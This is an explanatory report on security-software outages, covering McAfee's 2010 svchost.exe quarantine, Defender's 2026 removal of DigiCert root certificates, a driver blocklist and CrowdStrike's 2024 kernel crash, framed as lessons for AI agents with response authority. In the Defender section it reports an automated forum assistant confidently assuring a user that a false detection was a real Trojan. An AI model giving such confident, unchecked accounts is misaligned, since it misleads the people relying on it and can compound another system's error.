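# Outages Caused by Security Software Acting on Its Own

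## The powers of security software

Security software finds malicious activity on computers, networks and online accounts and tries to stop it. To do that, it needs the power to delete files, end programs, drop network traffic and lock people out of accounts. Since at least 2010, security products have mistakenly used these powers against the organisations that rely on them, disabling office computers, websites and cloud accounts.

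Security software can cause an outage by misjudging a file or by crashing, as two well-known cases show. In April 2010 an update led McAfee's antivirus software to classify svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs in order to run, as malicious, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. In July 2024 a product from the security company CrowdStrike took Windows down without having judged anything on the computer to be malicious. The product crashed while reading a faulty data file that the company had sent out, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains.

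The difference matters to organisations now deciding whether to let AI agents (systems built on a language model that investigate and act through tools) cut off a machine or disable an account without asking a person first. Security staff call such a step containment, and permission to take it without prior human approval is called response authority. Past outages are relevant to that decision only to the extent that their causes resemble mistakes an AI agent could make.

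### The main kinds of tool

Antivirus software checks files when someone downloads, opens or runs them, and looks mainly for characteristics of known malware (malicious software). The US standards agency NIST recommended in its 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* that the software first try to remove the malicious part of an infected file, and quarantine or delete the file if that fails. Quarantine moves a suspect file to a place where the rest of the system cannot use it. Quarantining a part of Windows can stop the computer, but antivirus software needs rights over those parts because malware infects them too.

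An endpoint sensor is a security program that runs on an endpoint, a computer such as a laptop or server. It monitors what files contain and what programs do, including which processes start, what they write to disk, and what they contact over the network. It can block a process, and many sensors can also isolate the whole machine from the network.

On Windows, sensors commonly run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and every other program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives the reasons. A kernel driver can see activity across the whole system, and Windows can notify it before a new process starts, so the driver can block the process. It can load early enough to catch malware that tries to load before the defences do. It also resists tampering, even by an intruder who has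 gained administrator rights. CrowdStrike made the same argument about early loading for its own driver in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2024).

The drawback of running security software in the kernel is that kernel code, in Microsoft's words, "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". If a word processor reads memory it isn't allowed to read, Windows closes it, but if a kernel driver does the same, Windows itself stops and shows a blue screen.

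Microsoft argues that vendors could keep a small driver in the kernel to collect data and enforce blocks, and do everything else, including reading updates, in user mode, where one program can crash without crashing the others. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it sells a competing security product and makes the operating system that crashed. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Microsoft concedes that it also uses kernel drivers for security. It has since worked on a platform that lets other vendors' products run outside the kernel, and an early step was a private preview for selected partners, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

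An intrusion prevention system usually sits inline, in the path of a network's traffic, where it analyses each packet and forwards the acceptable ones. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) distinguishes these systems from detection systems by their ability to act on what they find. They can end a connection, block an address or a user account, shut off all access to the server under attack, or reconfigure a firewall elsewhere. Being inline gives the system no rights on the computers whose traffic it handles, but it lets the system cut any of them off from the network.

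A web application firewall does similar work for websites by reading the content of each web request. Cloudflare (2025), whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors, describes its own version. A proxy holds the request body in memory for analysis, and a set of rules runs over the request. Each rule pairs a filter, which selects some of the traffic, with an action such as "block", "log" or "skip". Customers share Cloudflare's servers, so a fault in the system that runs the rules can affect many unrelated websites at once.

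Cloud and email providers also run abuse and fraud systems, which look for customers who send spam, pay with stolen cards or attack others from rented servers. These systems can suspend a customer's account, which can stop all the servers, databases and mail under it at once, even if they were working properly.

Certificate authorities issue the digital certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website of a bank, for example, and they can revoke them. A browser that learns of a revocation can refuse to connect, even though the bank's servers are running normally. A certificate authority can therefore make a website unreachable for some of its users without having access to the website's machines.

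### Code and detection content

Most tools that look for threats have two parts, the program's code and its detection content. Detection content is the data that defines what the code looks for, such as signatures (patterns that match known threats), rules, lists of bad addresses, and the features that a statistical model uses.

CrowdStrike's product, for example, separates code from content. The code includes "Template Types", which are like blank forms with fixed fields. The company's engineers fill in the fields to describe suspicious behaviour, and this content goes out from the company's cloud as data. Before the 2024 crash, a new version of the code went first to CrowdStrike's own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content went straight to sensors, several times a day according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024).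 The company promised customers finer control over the timing of content updates only after the crash.

Antivirus vendors release several updates a day because attackers produce new malware quickly. By 2013, NIST was describing toolkits that let unskilled people tailor malware to each victim, and it noted that one vendor might have a new signature several hours before another. Customers of the slower vendor are unprotected for those hours, and a local approval step lengthens the gap. NIST advised organisations to have their own administrators test and approve signature updates but also to keep signatures fully up to date, although these aims conflict. Speed has mostly taken priority over testing, because few IT departments could finish testing one update before the next arrived.

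Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* explicitly separates software updates from detection content updates in its account of how Defender for Endpoint is currently updated. Drivers and software change monthly, after weeks of testing. Detection content can change several times a day, and Microsoft considers it impossible to put content through the same process at that frequency, although it does release content in stages. Administrators can delay the monthly updates, for instance by 48 hours on critical machines. If they set no policy, Microsoft updates the device automatically. A separate setting controls detection content updates.

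After the crash, CrowdStrike stressed that its content was configuration data, not code or a driver. That is accurate, but a kernel driver had to read the file, and a driver that mishandles its data crashes just as a driver with a new bug does. Microsoft sends Defender's daily updates only to user-mode components, so that a bad update should not crash the operating system. This does much less to protect against a bad signature, because software running in user mode can still order the quarantine of a file that Windows needs.

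### From input to recovery

A security outage can pass through five steps: input, verdict, action, spread and recovery. The input is whatever the tool reads, including files, web requests, sign-in attempts and the tool's own detection content, which the vendor supplies.

The verdict is the tool's classification of the input. When it calls something legitimate malicious, the result is a false positive. NIST's glossary entry *False Positive* includes the definition "an instance in which a security tool incorrectly classifies benign content as malicious", and the same idea extends to connections, accounts and actions. Precision measures how far anyone can trust a "malicious" verdict:

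precision = correct "malicious" verdicts ÷ all "malicious" verdicts

A tool that blocks 1,000 connections, 990 of them hostile, has a precision of 99%. Where attacks are rare, precision can be poor even if the tool blocks only a tiny fraction of legitimate traffic. Precision also counts all mistakes equally, so wrongly quarantining ten screensavers lowers it as much as wrongly quarantining ten copies of svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run.

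NIST's 2007 guide says that reducing false positives usually means missing more attacks, and that many organisations accept extra false positives to miss fewer attacks. The drawback it names is the analysts' time, which is right as long as a detection only raises an alert for a person to read. When the software blocks traffic on its own, each false positive disrupts users, so a setting that was sensible for alerts may be a bad one for blocking.

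The verdict affects a machine when the software acts on it. McAfee's software quarantined svchost.exe, and Windows machines then shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*.

Spread determines how many systems one wrong action can harm, a number called the action's blast radius. Central management tools enlarge it because they distribute changes quickly to many machines. In 2010, the software that companies used to distribute McAfee's updates appears to have helped a faulty one spread faster. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, a notice from a security monitoring project, reported at the time that the software could not then deliver the correction because the affected machines had lost their network connections.

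Recovery depends on whether anyone can still reach the broken systems. On 5 December 2025, a configuration change made part of Cloudflare's network return errors. The company's engineers could still reach the affected systems, so they reversed the change centrally, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

### What goes wrong

A useful test for any outage is whether a detector that never made mistakes would have prevented it. Such a detector would have prevented McAfee's 2010 outage, because the cause was a wrong verdict. Network tools run the same risk. NIST pointed out that administrators can write their own intrusion prevention signature for a new threat in minutes, hours ahead of the antivirus vendors, but that a poorly written one can block harmless activity.

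Even a perfect detector would not have prevented CrowdStrike's crash, because the tool broke while running. The same is true of Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, two weeks before the December one. A file that Cloudflare's bot-detection system used doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software, which then failed, according to chief executive Matthew Prince (quoted in Willison, 2025).

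The remaining cause is a rule that does harm even when the software follows it correctly. With application whitelisting, for example, a computer runs only the programs on an approved list, so it refuses a harmless program that somebody forgot to add. The software has not misjudged the program, because the rule does not test whether it is malicious. NIST advised running such a tool in a logging-only mode first to find the omissions. Account lockout has a similar problem. Windows 11 by default locks an account after ten failed sign-ins, which stops password guessing but also lets a stranger shut out the owner by typing ten wrong passwords. Certificate authorities face a more serious version, since industry rules can oblige them to revoke certificates with technical defects on a short deadline, whether or not anyone has misused them.

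Each cause needs a different fix. Better detection reduces wrong verdicts, and testing and isolation help when the tool itself breaks. A harmful rule needs an exception or a rewrite, because more accurate software will only apply it more consistently.

### How far the software acted alone

How independently security software acts varies widely. It is most independent when its own verdict triggers the action, as when antivirus software quarantines a file that no person has looked at. An AI agent with authority to respond to threats would work this way.

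In other cases, an update installs itself without the customer's approval, although people at the vendor decided to release it. CrowdStrike's crash was one such case, and McAfee's outage combined this kind of update with an automatic verdict.

Sometimes a person decides on a change and the security software applies it everywhere at once. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's staff were raising a limit so that the firewall could protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. They rolled out that change gradually, but an internal testing tool did not support the new limit, so they switched the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. This exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

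Outages that began with a security tool's decision are the closest precedent for an AI agent's mistakes, because they involve machine judgement. The other outages are still relevant, because an AI agent is also software that a vendor updates and a customer may run on thousands of machines.

### What happens when the tool itself fails

Designers can decide in advance what a tool does after an internal error. A tool that fails open lets everything through, while one that fails closed blocks everything. One that fails stale keeps using the last version that worked, like a weather app that still shows this morning's forecast after the phone loses its signal.

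A web firewall that fails open keeps the site available but unprotected, which also gives attackers a reason to try to break the firewall. One that fails closed blocks both attackers and customers. Failing stale, which means falling back on an earlier version of the rules, seems best in most cases because yesterday's rules catch nearly everything that today's do. However, it leaves the site exposed to the newest threats, and it works only if the firewall notices the error and has a good earlier version available.

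After the December outage, Cloudflare said it was replacing "hard-fail" logic that it had applied incorrectly. If a configuration file was corrupt, its systems would return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open (let traffic through) or fail closed (block it). *Code Orange* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's third-party summary of Cloudflare's later work, reports that by 2026 the company preferred to fail stale, meaning to keep using the last good configuration, over failing open or closed.

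When security software runs in the kernel, an error can crash the operating system before the software can fall back on anything. CrowdStrike had designed the component that reads its sensor's content to handle faulty files, but the error of July 2024 got past that handling and crashed Windows.

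## Antivirus that quarantines legitimate files

When antivirus software mistakes a legitimate file for malware, it quarantines the file. The harm depends mainly on what relied on the file and how many computers had it. In 2010 McAfee's software removed a file that Windows XP could not run without. In 2026 Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software that comes with Windows, removed two certificates that Windows uses to check websites and signed programs. The computers kept running, so the mistake was much easier to correct than McAfee's.

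### McAfee's update of 21 April 2010

McAfee released detection content almost daily, in numbered files called DATs. DAT 5958 went out at 9 a.m. US Eastern time on 21 April 2010, according to a company statement published that day by the security news site Krebs on Security (2010). It included a detection for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that McAfee described as attacking Windows' own program files and memory (IEEE Spectrum, *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*).

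Windows runs many of its background services inside copies of one program, svchost.exe. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring centre, told Krebs on Security that malware often injects code into those copies. A signature for this virus therefore had to match infected system files but not clean ones. McAfee's signature wasn't specific enough to do that, according to 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), an administrator's notes on a question session with a McAfee engineer.

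On a computer running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the failure went as follows:

1. The scanner compared svchost.exe with the new signature, found a match and reported W32/Wecorl.a.
2. It tried to clean the file and failed, presumably because the file held no virus code to remove. An error message that DShield reproduced records the failed cleaning, after which the scanner refused other programs access to the file.
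3. It quarantined svchost.exe or, on some machines, deleted it.
4. The services that ran inside svchost.exe failed. One of them handles remote procedure calls, through which parts of Windows ask each other to do work, and Windows XP shuts down when that service fails.
5. The computer restarted without the file and shut down again.

In its alert that day, Microsoft also described computers that stayed on but had no network connection, and others that stopped with a blue screen.

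McAfee said the fault did not affect companies that had left a feature called "Scan Processes on Enable" off, the default setting, according to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010). If so, the affected organisations had chosen more thorough scanning than McAfee's standard configuration.

The failures spread within hours. By about 10:30 a.m., the University of Kentucky's hospital had found the problem on around 40 per cent of its computers, and staff switched to paper, according to the Kentucky Kernel's *McAfee update infects hospital computers* (2010). eWeek reported that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries.

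### Why the correction could not follow the update

Large organisations ran McAfee's antivirus through a central server program called ePolicy Orchestrator, which collected each new DAT and passed it to every computer. An optional setting, Global Update, pushed each DAT out as soon as the server had it, so the organisations with the fastest distribution received the faulty file first.

McAfee also had no quick way to stop distributing the file. 404 Tech Support reports that the company copied each DAT to many download servers and had no central one to switch off. By 1:56 p.m. Eastern, nearly five hours after the release, McAfee said it had removed the update from its servers for corporate customers, but this did not help computers that had already installed it.

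McAfee released a corrected file, DAT 5959, the same day. Computers without networking could not download it, and those that received it were still missing svchost.exe because detection updates do not restore files the scanner has removed. McAfee also issued a small patch called EXTRA.DAT and warned in the instructions that it only suppressed the detection.

Some administrators managed to repair machines remotely. One wrote under the DShield notice that his team had used the central server to stop the faulty DAT from spreading and return some machines to the previous version. Another used a Windows startup script to copy the fix, EXTRA.DAT, onto each computer during its restart cycle. This worked only where the software had left svchost.exe in place.

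Everyone else had to visit each machine. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) reprints McAfee's instructions, which began with a warning to people whose computers had reported the virus not to restart them yet. A technician then had to download a repair tool on a working computer, copy it to a USB stick or CD, and run it on each broken machine, if necessary in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows for repairs. The tool suppressed the detection and looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe in two Windows folders and then in quarantine. If it found none, the technician could copy the file from another computer with the same version of Windows.

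Repairs were harder because some of the broken PCs had also lost the use of their USB ports, according to IEEE Spectrum. The same article cites an estimate from the head of a computer forensics company that each PC would take about 30 minutes of manual work. A reader of Channel Futures, a trade publication, posted a staff email from a large US health system that reported roughly 8,000 failed PCs. At 30 minutes each, repairing them would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of work for one person.

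### What McAfee said about testing and scale

McAfee said publicly that a recent change to its test environment had let the faulty file through. In a notice to corporate customers, it added that it had not tested the file on Windows XP Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its business antivirus, according to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010). That version of Windows was widespread at the time.

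According to 404 Tech Support, the gap arose because an engineer with about 15 years at McAfee had changed the test environment to match a government defence customer's, and nobody changed it back. The three accounts are consistent, but the detail about the defence customer comes only from the administrator's notes.

McAfee promised extra tests for releases that touch critical system files. It also planned to test each DAT in its main laboratory, in a second laboratory and on its own office computers before release. An IEEE Spectrum writer thought the company had made similar promises after another false positive in 2008.

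The number of computers that failed is uncertain. McAfee told Channel Futures that the incident affected less than half of one per cent of its enterprise accounts, while Dark Reading gives the company's figure as less than one per cent of enterprise customers. These percentages are a poor guide to the number of computers, because an account can cover one small office or a company with tens of thousands of PCs. McAfee refused to say how many machines were affected, and the highest outside guess that IEEE Spectrum found was 300,000.

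Figures for individual victims suggest that the update affected at least tens of thousands of machines. A security researcher told Dark Reading that Sweden's largest local telephone company had lost 17,000 machines and Swedish municipalities another 10,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* mentions a US multinational with 50,000 PCs restarting. Adding the 8,000 at the health system brings the total to 85,000, though all four figures are second-hand.

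### Microsoft Defender and the DigiCert certificates

The Defender case began with a real attack on DigiCert, a large certificate authority. In April 2026, attackers contacted its support staff through web chat and sent them a malicious file inside a ZIP archive. They used the access they gained to obtain activation codes for code-signing certificates, which software companies use to prove that a program comes from them. *When Certificate Trust Fails*, a blog post by the application control vendor Airlock Digital, describes the attack. ThreatLocker, another security vendor, reports that the attackers generated 27 certificates and that DigiCert revoked 60, the other 33 as a precaution. Some of the certificates had been used to sign Zhong Stealer, a data-stealing program.

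Microsoft then added a Defender detection named Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha, dated 30 April on its threat page. Early on 3 May, administrators around the world began seeing high-severity alerts from it. The detection had matched two root certificates unrelated to the attack, DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4.

These are root certificates. Windows keeps one for each certificate authority it trusts, in a list called the trust store. When a browser connects to a bank, Windows checks that a chain of signatures links the bank's certificate to a root on the list. If the root is missing, the check fails even if nothing is wrong with the bank's certificate.

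An antivirus program is sometimes right to remove a certificate file, even though the file doesn't run. *Microsoft*, a blog post by Censys, a company that catalogues certificates across the internet, explains that an attacker who adds a rogue root certificate to the trust store can make Windows accept fake websites.

In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, Hussain (2026) reported that Defender's scanning process deleted the two registry entries that held the certificates on affected machines and logged a successful quarantine. The process ran with the highest system privileges. The registry is the database where Windows keeps its settings, including the trust store.

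The effects were slower and less certain than in 2010. According to *Cerdigent was a false positive. Check what Defender actually removed*, a post on the small security blog Patch Day Alert, errors would appear over days because Windows remembers certificate chains it has already checked. The post warned that browsers could show warnings, connections to outside services could fail and legitimate software could stop passing its signature check. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, also describes these effects as possibilities.

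The best-documented losses came from how people reacted to the alerts. Some organisations thought the infections were real and rebuilt entire systems, according to Underhill (2026) in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*. They had reason to worry because the alert named a Trojan and, as Censys notes, kept returning after quick scans.

The affected machines still had working networks, so they could receive the correction the same way they had received the mistake. On the afternoon of 3 May, a moderator replied in another forum thread, *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha* (Sandlund, 2026), that update 1.449.430.0 had resolved the problem. The reply came less than four hours after the thread began and about 11 hours after the first wave of alerts. DigiCert said that the certificates Defender had removed should return automatically once it updated (Hanspal,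 2026, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*). On machines without internet access, an administrator had to import the certificates from a healthy computer.

Microsoft may have been lucky in which certificates the detection matched. Patch Day Alert warned that Windows Update could have trouble connecting where its path relied on a DigiCert certificate. If the detection had removed a root certificate that Defender needed to fetch its own updates, the repair could have become manual, as McAfee's did.

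### What the Defender detection was meant to catch

Published accounts disagree about which update contained the fault. VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender false positive flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* cites Microsoft's change log, which lists the detection in version 1.449.424.0. iTnews (2026) names 1.449.425.0, and Airlock Digital attributes the fault to both versions, which it dates to 3 May. None of these accounts explains the gap of several days between the detection's publication and the flood of alerts, which may be the source of part of the confusion. They agree that version 1.449.430.0 fixed the fault.

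The detection's purpose is also only partly clear. Microsoft said it added detections after reports of compromised certificates, then found that the detections triggered false alerts. This explains the timing, but the two roots were not among the 60 revoked certificates. iTnews could not establish whether any malware called Cerdigent existed.

Underhill describes the detection logic as overly broad, which suggests a loose rule that caught more than Microsoft intended. Notebookcheck instead reports that the detection matched the cryptographic hashes of the two roots. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and a hash match is as narrow as a detection can be. If that account is right, the two hashes were listed by mistake, and someone could have caught the error by looking them up. According to Airlock Digital, Microsoft promised a preliminary and a final report on the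 incident, which could show which account is correct.

In one forum thread, an automated assistant on Microsoft's site answered Hussain's question within 20 seconds, saying that the deletions were expected and that Defender had successfully removed a Trojan. It added that the clean-up should not need reversing by hand. About 45 minutes later, another user compared one certificate's fingerprint with DigiCert's published list and recognised it as a legitimate root. A Microsoft moderator confirmed this the next day.

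The assistant accepted Defender's verdict as fact and built an explanation around it. The user checked outside Defender, and a single lookup was enough. An AI agent with authority to act on alerts that handled them as the assistant did could make another product's mistake worse, for example by isolating every machine that had reported the Trojan. This is only one answer, though, and the automated reply to Sandlund was more careful. It said it had no information that this was a known false positive and explained how to submit a suspect file to Microsoft for analysis.

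### A vulnerable driver and broken backups

In April 2026 Windows also blocked a file for a sound reason and still broke people's software. Microsoft keeps a blocklist of kernel drivers with known security holes, and Windows refuses to load them. Attackers can install such a driver themselves to gain access to the kernel. Patch Day Alert reports that the criminal group Scattered Spider did this with an old Intel network driver and used it to disable several security products.

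Updates from 14 April onwards added vulnerable versions of psmounterex.sys to a blocklist. Backup programs use this driver to open a stored copy of a disk as a drive. Programs that relied on it, including Macrium Reflect, Acronis Cyber Protect Cloud, NinjaOne Backup and UrBackup Server, could then fail to open or manage those copies. Some users saw timeouts when they tried to restore from them, according to iTnews.

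The driver had a dangerous flaw, dating from 2019 or earlier, which a 2023 advisory rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. More accurate detection would not have helped, because Windows had identified the driver correctly. Users needed a version without the flaw, or enough notice to find one. Microsoft did not explain why it waited until 2026 to block the driver. After a delay of years, a few more weeks of warning would probably have added little risk. For an organisation that needed to restore a lost server that week, the block could do more harm than the vulnerability.

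### Earlier false positives

McAfee had made a similar mistake before 2010. Its DAT 4715 update labelled many ordinary programs as a virus called W95/CTX, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up*. An eWeek article, apparently about the same fault, reports that McAfee's restoration tool could be distributed through ePolicy Orchestrator. Dark Reading describes an earlier case, around 2005, in which an unnamed antivirus vendor's update deleted customers' email for hours.

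| Case | What the software removed | Result | How repair reached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed vendor, about 2005 | Email | Hours of deleted messages | Not reported |
| McAfee DAT 4715, before 2010 | Many ordinary programs | Programs in quarantine or deleted | Restoration tool, apparently through the central server |
| McAfee DAT 5958, 2010 | svchost.exe | Repeated shutdowns, lost networking | Mostly by hand, one computer at a time |
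| Microsoft Defender, 2026 | Two DigiCert root certificates | False alerts, risk of failed certificate checks | Automatic update on most machines |

DAT 4715 affected more kinds of file than DAT 5958, but repair was easier if the computers could still reach the server. Customers could choose what the software did when cleaning failed. eWeek reports that McAfee had a tool for those who had chosen quarantine, but was still investigating whether it could build one for those who had chosen deletion. Quarantine keeps the file, so a later correction can restore it.

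### Why common files matter most

A rough formula gives the blast radius of one wrong detection:

machines harmed = machines that receive the faulty content × share of them that hold the matched item

A faulty signature harms more computers when the file it matches is common. If a vendor sends one to a million computers, it harms 900,000 when the file is on nine in ten of them and 100 when the file is on one in 10,000.

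The formula leaves out how much depends on the file. A file can be rare worldwide but common in one place, such as a booking program that a hospital wrote for itself and may run on every desk. If the antivirus removes it, that stops bookings across the hospital, but the vendor sees only an obscure file on a tiny share of its customers' machines.

### Known-good files, prevalence checks and protected files

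Vendors have three main ways to catch a false positive before it does harm. The first is to test each new batch of detection content against a known-good set, a large collection of legitimate files, and delay the release until someone has examined any matches. The set has to include the many versions of each Windows file, since a signature can match one version but not another.

Testing against a complete set of files can still miss a fault that depends on how the antivirus is set up. McAfee's failure involved one combination of Windows and antivirus versions and, by the company's account, a setting for scanning programs already running. Scanning svchost.exe as a file on disk might not have triggered it. Tests on whole computers set up like customers' computers can catch such faults. The two DigiCert root certificates are present on standard Windows installations, so a test on one ordinary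 PC should have exposed Defender's error before release.

Known-good sets also miss software the vendor has never seen, such as the hospital's booking program. After the 2010 failure, McAfee planned a laboratory where customers could submit a copy of their standard PC setup for testing. Such testing helps only customers who send a copy and replace it whenever their software changes.

A prevalence check tests a new detection against data on how common files are. Many antivirus products can report the hashes of files they encounter to the vendor's cloud service, which can count how many machines have each file and for how long. If a new detection matches a file that has been on millions of computers for years, it is probably wrong, and the vendor can hold it back. A virus that infects a common file changes its contents and therefore its hash, so the infected copy still looks rare and the detection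 goes ahead.

Checking how common a file is works badly for new files. On the day a company releases a program, the legitimate file is as rare as fresh malware, and the hospital's booking program will always be rare. Offline computers can't reach the service to run the check. The check also has to cover everything the software can remove, including certificates. A count would have shown at once that the two root certificates were on almost every Windows machine, and Censys' records showed that Microsoft's own root programme trusted both.

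The third safeguard is a protected-file list, which contains files that the antivirus must not remove even if they match a signature. McAfee planned to include a large list of critical system files in Artemis, its cloud-based detection service, according to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Apologizes for Win XP Antivirus Meltdown*. Such a list can stop a bad signature from removing these files after all the earlier tests have missed it. However, malware can hide in protected files, and W32/Wecorl.a attacked the kind of file that such a list would protect.

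A list of files exempt from scanning can let malware through, depending on how it identifies them. In 2010, a former McAfee engineering director advised customers to exclude svchost.exe from scanning until they had the corrected DAT. If an exclusion goes by name alone, malware with that name can also escape the scan. A digital signature is harder to fake, but the DigiCert attackers obtained genuine certificates in the names of real companies. Airlock Digital searched a public malware database for files signed with those certificates and found one named mstsc.exe, the name of Windows' remote desktop program. It was signed with a certificate in the name of the Chinese company Tencent, and no antivirus engine had flagged it. The file was not necessarily malicious, but its name and signature were not enough to show that it was safe.

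Hashes of known versions avoid both problems, but the vendor must add new ones each time Microsoft updates Windows, and the new files have no protection until it does. If a listed file seems to be infected, the software could raise an alert or replace the file with a clean copy, and leave quarantine to a person. The computer then keeps working, but if the file is infected and no clean copy is available, it also keeps running the malware until someone responds.

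## The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

The McAfee and Defender failures came from wrong verdicts, but CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor did far more damage on 19 July 2024 without making one. A data file called Channel File 291 set off the crash by exposing a flaw that had been in the sensor's code for almost five months. CrowdStrike had tested the code and released four sets of detection rules for it without triggering the flaw.

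### How new content reaches the sensor

CrowdStrike sends out detection content, which it calls Rapid Response Content, between software versions. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the parts of the system that handle this content on its way to a customer's computer.

An engineer creates a Template Instance by filling in a Template Type, one of the blank forms in the sensor's code. The Template Instance is a rule with one pattern for each field. The patterns are written as regular expressions, a notation for describing text. A pattern might match only names that begin with "admin", and a wildcard matches anything.

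CrowdStrike packs the finished rules into a numbered channel file, and a program in its cloud called the Content Validator checks them before release. Sensors download the file and save it to disk. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter then reads the file and compares the rules with activity on the computer. Depending on the customer's settings, the sensor records a match, raises an alert or blocks the activity.

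CrowdStrike's kernel driver, csagent.sys, supplies the information for these comparisons. It also ran the comparisons for Channel File 291, so any serious error in them would happen inside the kernel.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Version 7.11 of the sensor, released on 28 February 2024, added a Template Type for attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike defined the new type with 21 fields, but the sensor code that gathered information about each pipe supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's build tools did not check that the two numbers matched, so the company shipped the version with the mismatch.

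This did no harm while field 21 held a wildcard, because the software does not check a value when any value will do. For example, a smaller form might have three fields while the sensor supplies only a program's name and a pipe's name. The rule "program: mail.exe, pipe: any, user: any" works because the software never looks up the user. If an engineer changes the last entry to "user: guest", the software tries to read a third value that does not exist.

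CrowdStrike's checks missed the problem because they either used a wildcard in field 21 or did not run the code that would fail:

| Check or release | Pattern in field 21 | Values supplied | Did the software fetch value 21? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests of version 7.11 | Wildcard | 20 | No | Passed |
| Stress test, 5 March | Wildcard | 20 | No | Passed |
| Four rules released 5 March to 24 April | Wildcard | 20 | No | Worked |
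| Content Validator, before the 19 July release | Specific pattern | None (it assumed 21) | No | Passed |
| Customers' computers, 19 July | Specific pattern | 20 | Yes | Crashed |

The automated development tests consisted of 12 fixed cases. Staff had chosen the data by hand, with a wildcard in field 21 every time. The stress test measured things like computer load and the number of detections, using a rule that matched every possible value. Such a rule is a reasonable way to create a heavy load, but it never makes the software fetch value 21.

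The Content Validator checked the rule that later caused the crash against the form's definition, which wrongly listed 21 values, and found no error. The screen where engineers wrote rules used the same definition, so it included a field that the sensor could not fill.

CrowdStrike said it released the July rules based on the March stress test, its trust in the Validator and the success of earlier rules. That success was weak evidence because no earlier rule had used field 21. The company did not test each new rule in the Content Interpreter before release. If it had loaded the July file on one Windows computer with an affected sensor, the computer would almost certainly have crashed.

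### The crash

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules for named pipes to gather data on possible new attack techniques. One had a specific pattern in field 21.

The next time Windows notified the driver about a pipe, the driver prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each value. The Content Interpreter then read a 21st position, past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. The number stored there was not a valid address. The code checked that the number was not zero, since zero would have meant a missing value, and then tried to read from that address.

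The Content Interpreter's safeguards against faulty content did not prevent Windows from crashing. According to the crash record that CrowdStrike published, the error was of a type that a program's own error handling cannot catch.

Restarting usually didn't help. The faulty file was still on the disk and the driver loads early in startup, so the computer tended to load the same rules and crash again.

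CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) responded to claims in some outside reports that attackers could exploit the flaw. It argued that the bad read gave an attacker no way to write to memory or take control of the computer, because the software only compared the value with a pattern. It also described how the sensor confirms that it is talking to CrowdStrike's servers and that the file has not changed on the way. These checks did not prevent the crash, because the July file really did come from CrowdStrike.

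Each version of the sensor also goes through a Microsoft certification programme, which tests it with the channel files current at the time. Every version that crashed had been certified before the July file existed.

### How far it spread

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing them. The crash could affect only Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later and received the file in that time. It was just after midnight in New York, so office PCs switched off for the night avoided the crash, but servers running overnight did not. Staying a version or two behind protected customers only if their version was older than 7.11.

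In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the next day, Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of the total, but did not explain how it arrived at that figure. If the estimate is right, an average of about 109,000 computers a minute received the file. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by many organisations that run critical services.

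### Repair at each machine

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, as McAfee's customers had found in 2010. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the fix was to start each computer in safe mode and delete the faulty file. That takes a few minutes at a desk, but a company might have thousands of computers, including display screens high on a wall or servers in a locked room in another city.

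Accounts differ on how much of this work administrators could automate. Hospital researchers wrote a year later that someone needed direct physical access to each computer. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* said that some administrators might be able to automate the fix, and Microsoft published scripts for doing so. Microsoft also said that CrowdStrike had helped it develop a way to speed up repairs on Azure, its cloud service. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, could slow a repair because it may ask for a recovery key before a technician can reach the files, though TechTarget reported a possible workaround.

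CrowdStrike reported that by 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent as many Windows sensors were online as before the update. The number normally varies by about one per cent from week to week, according to the company, so the count can't show whether the remaining one per cent were broken or just switched off. Even if only 8.5 million computers had been running the sensor, one per cent would be 85,000.

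### What the outage did to hospitals

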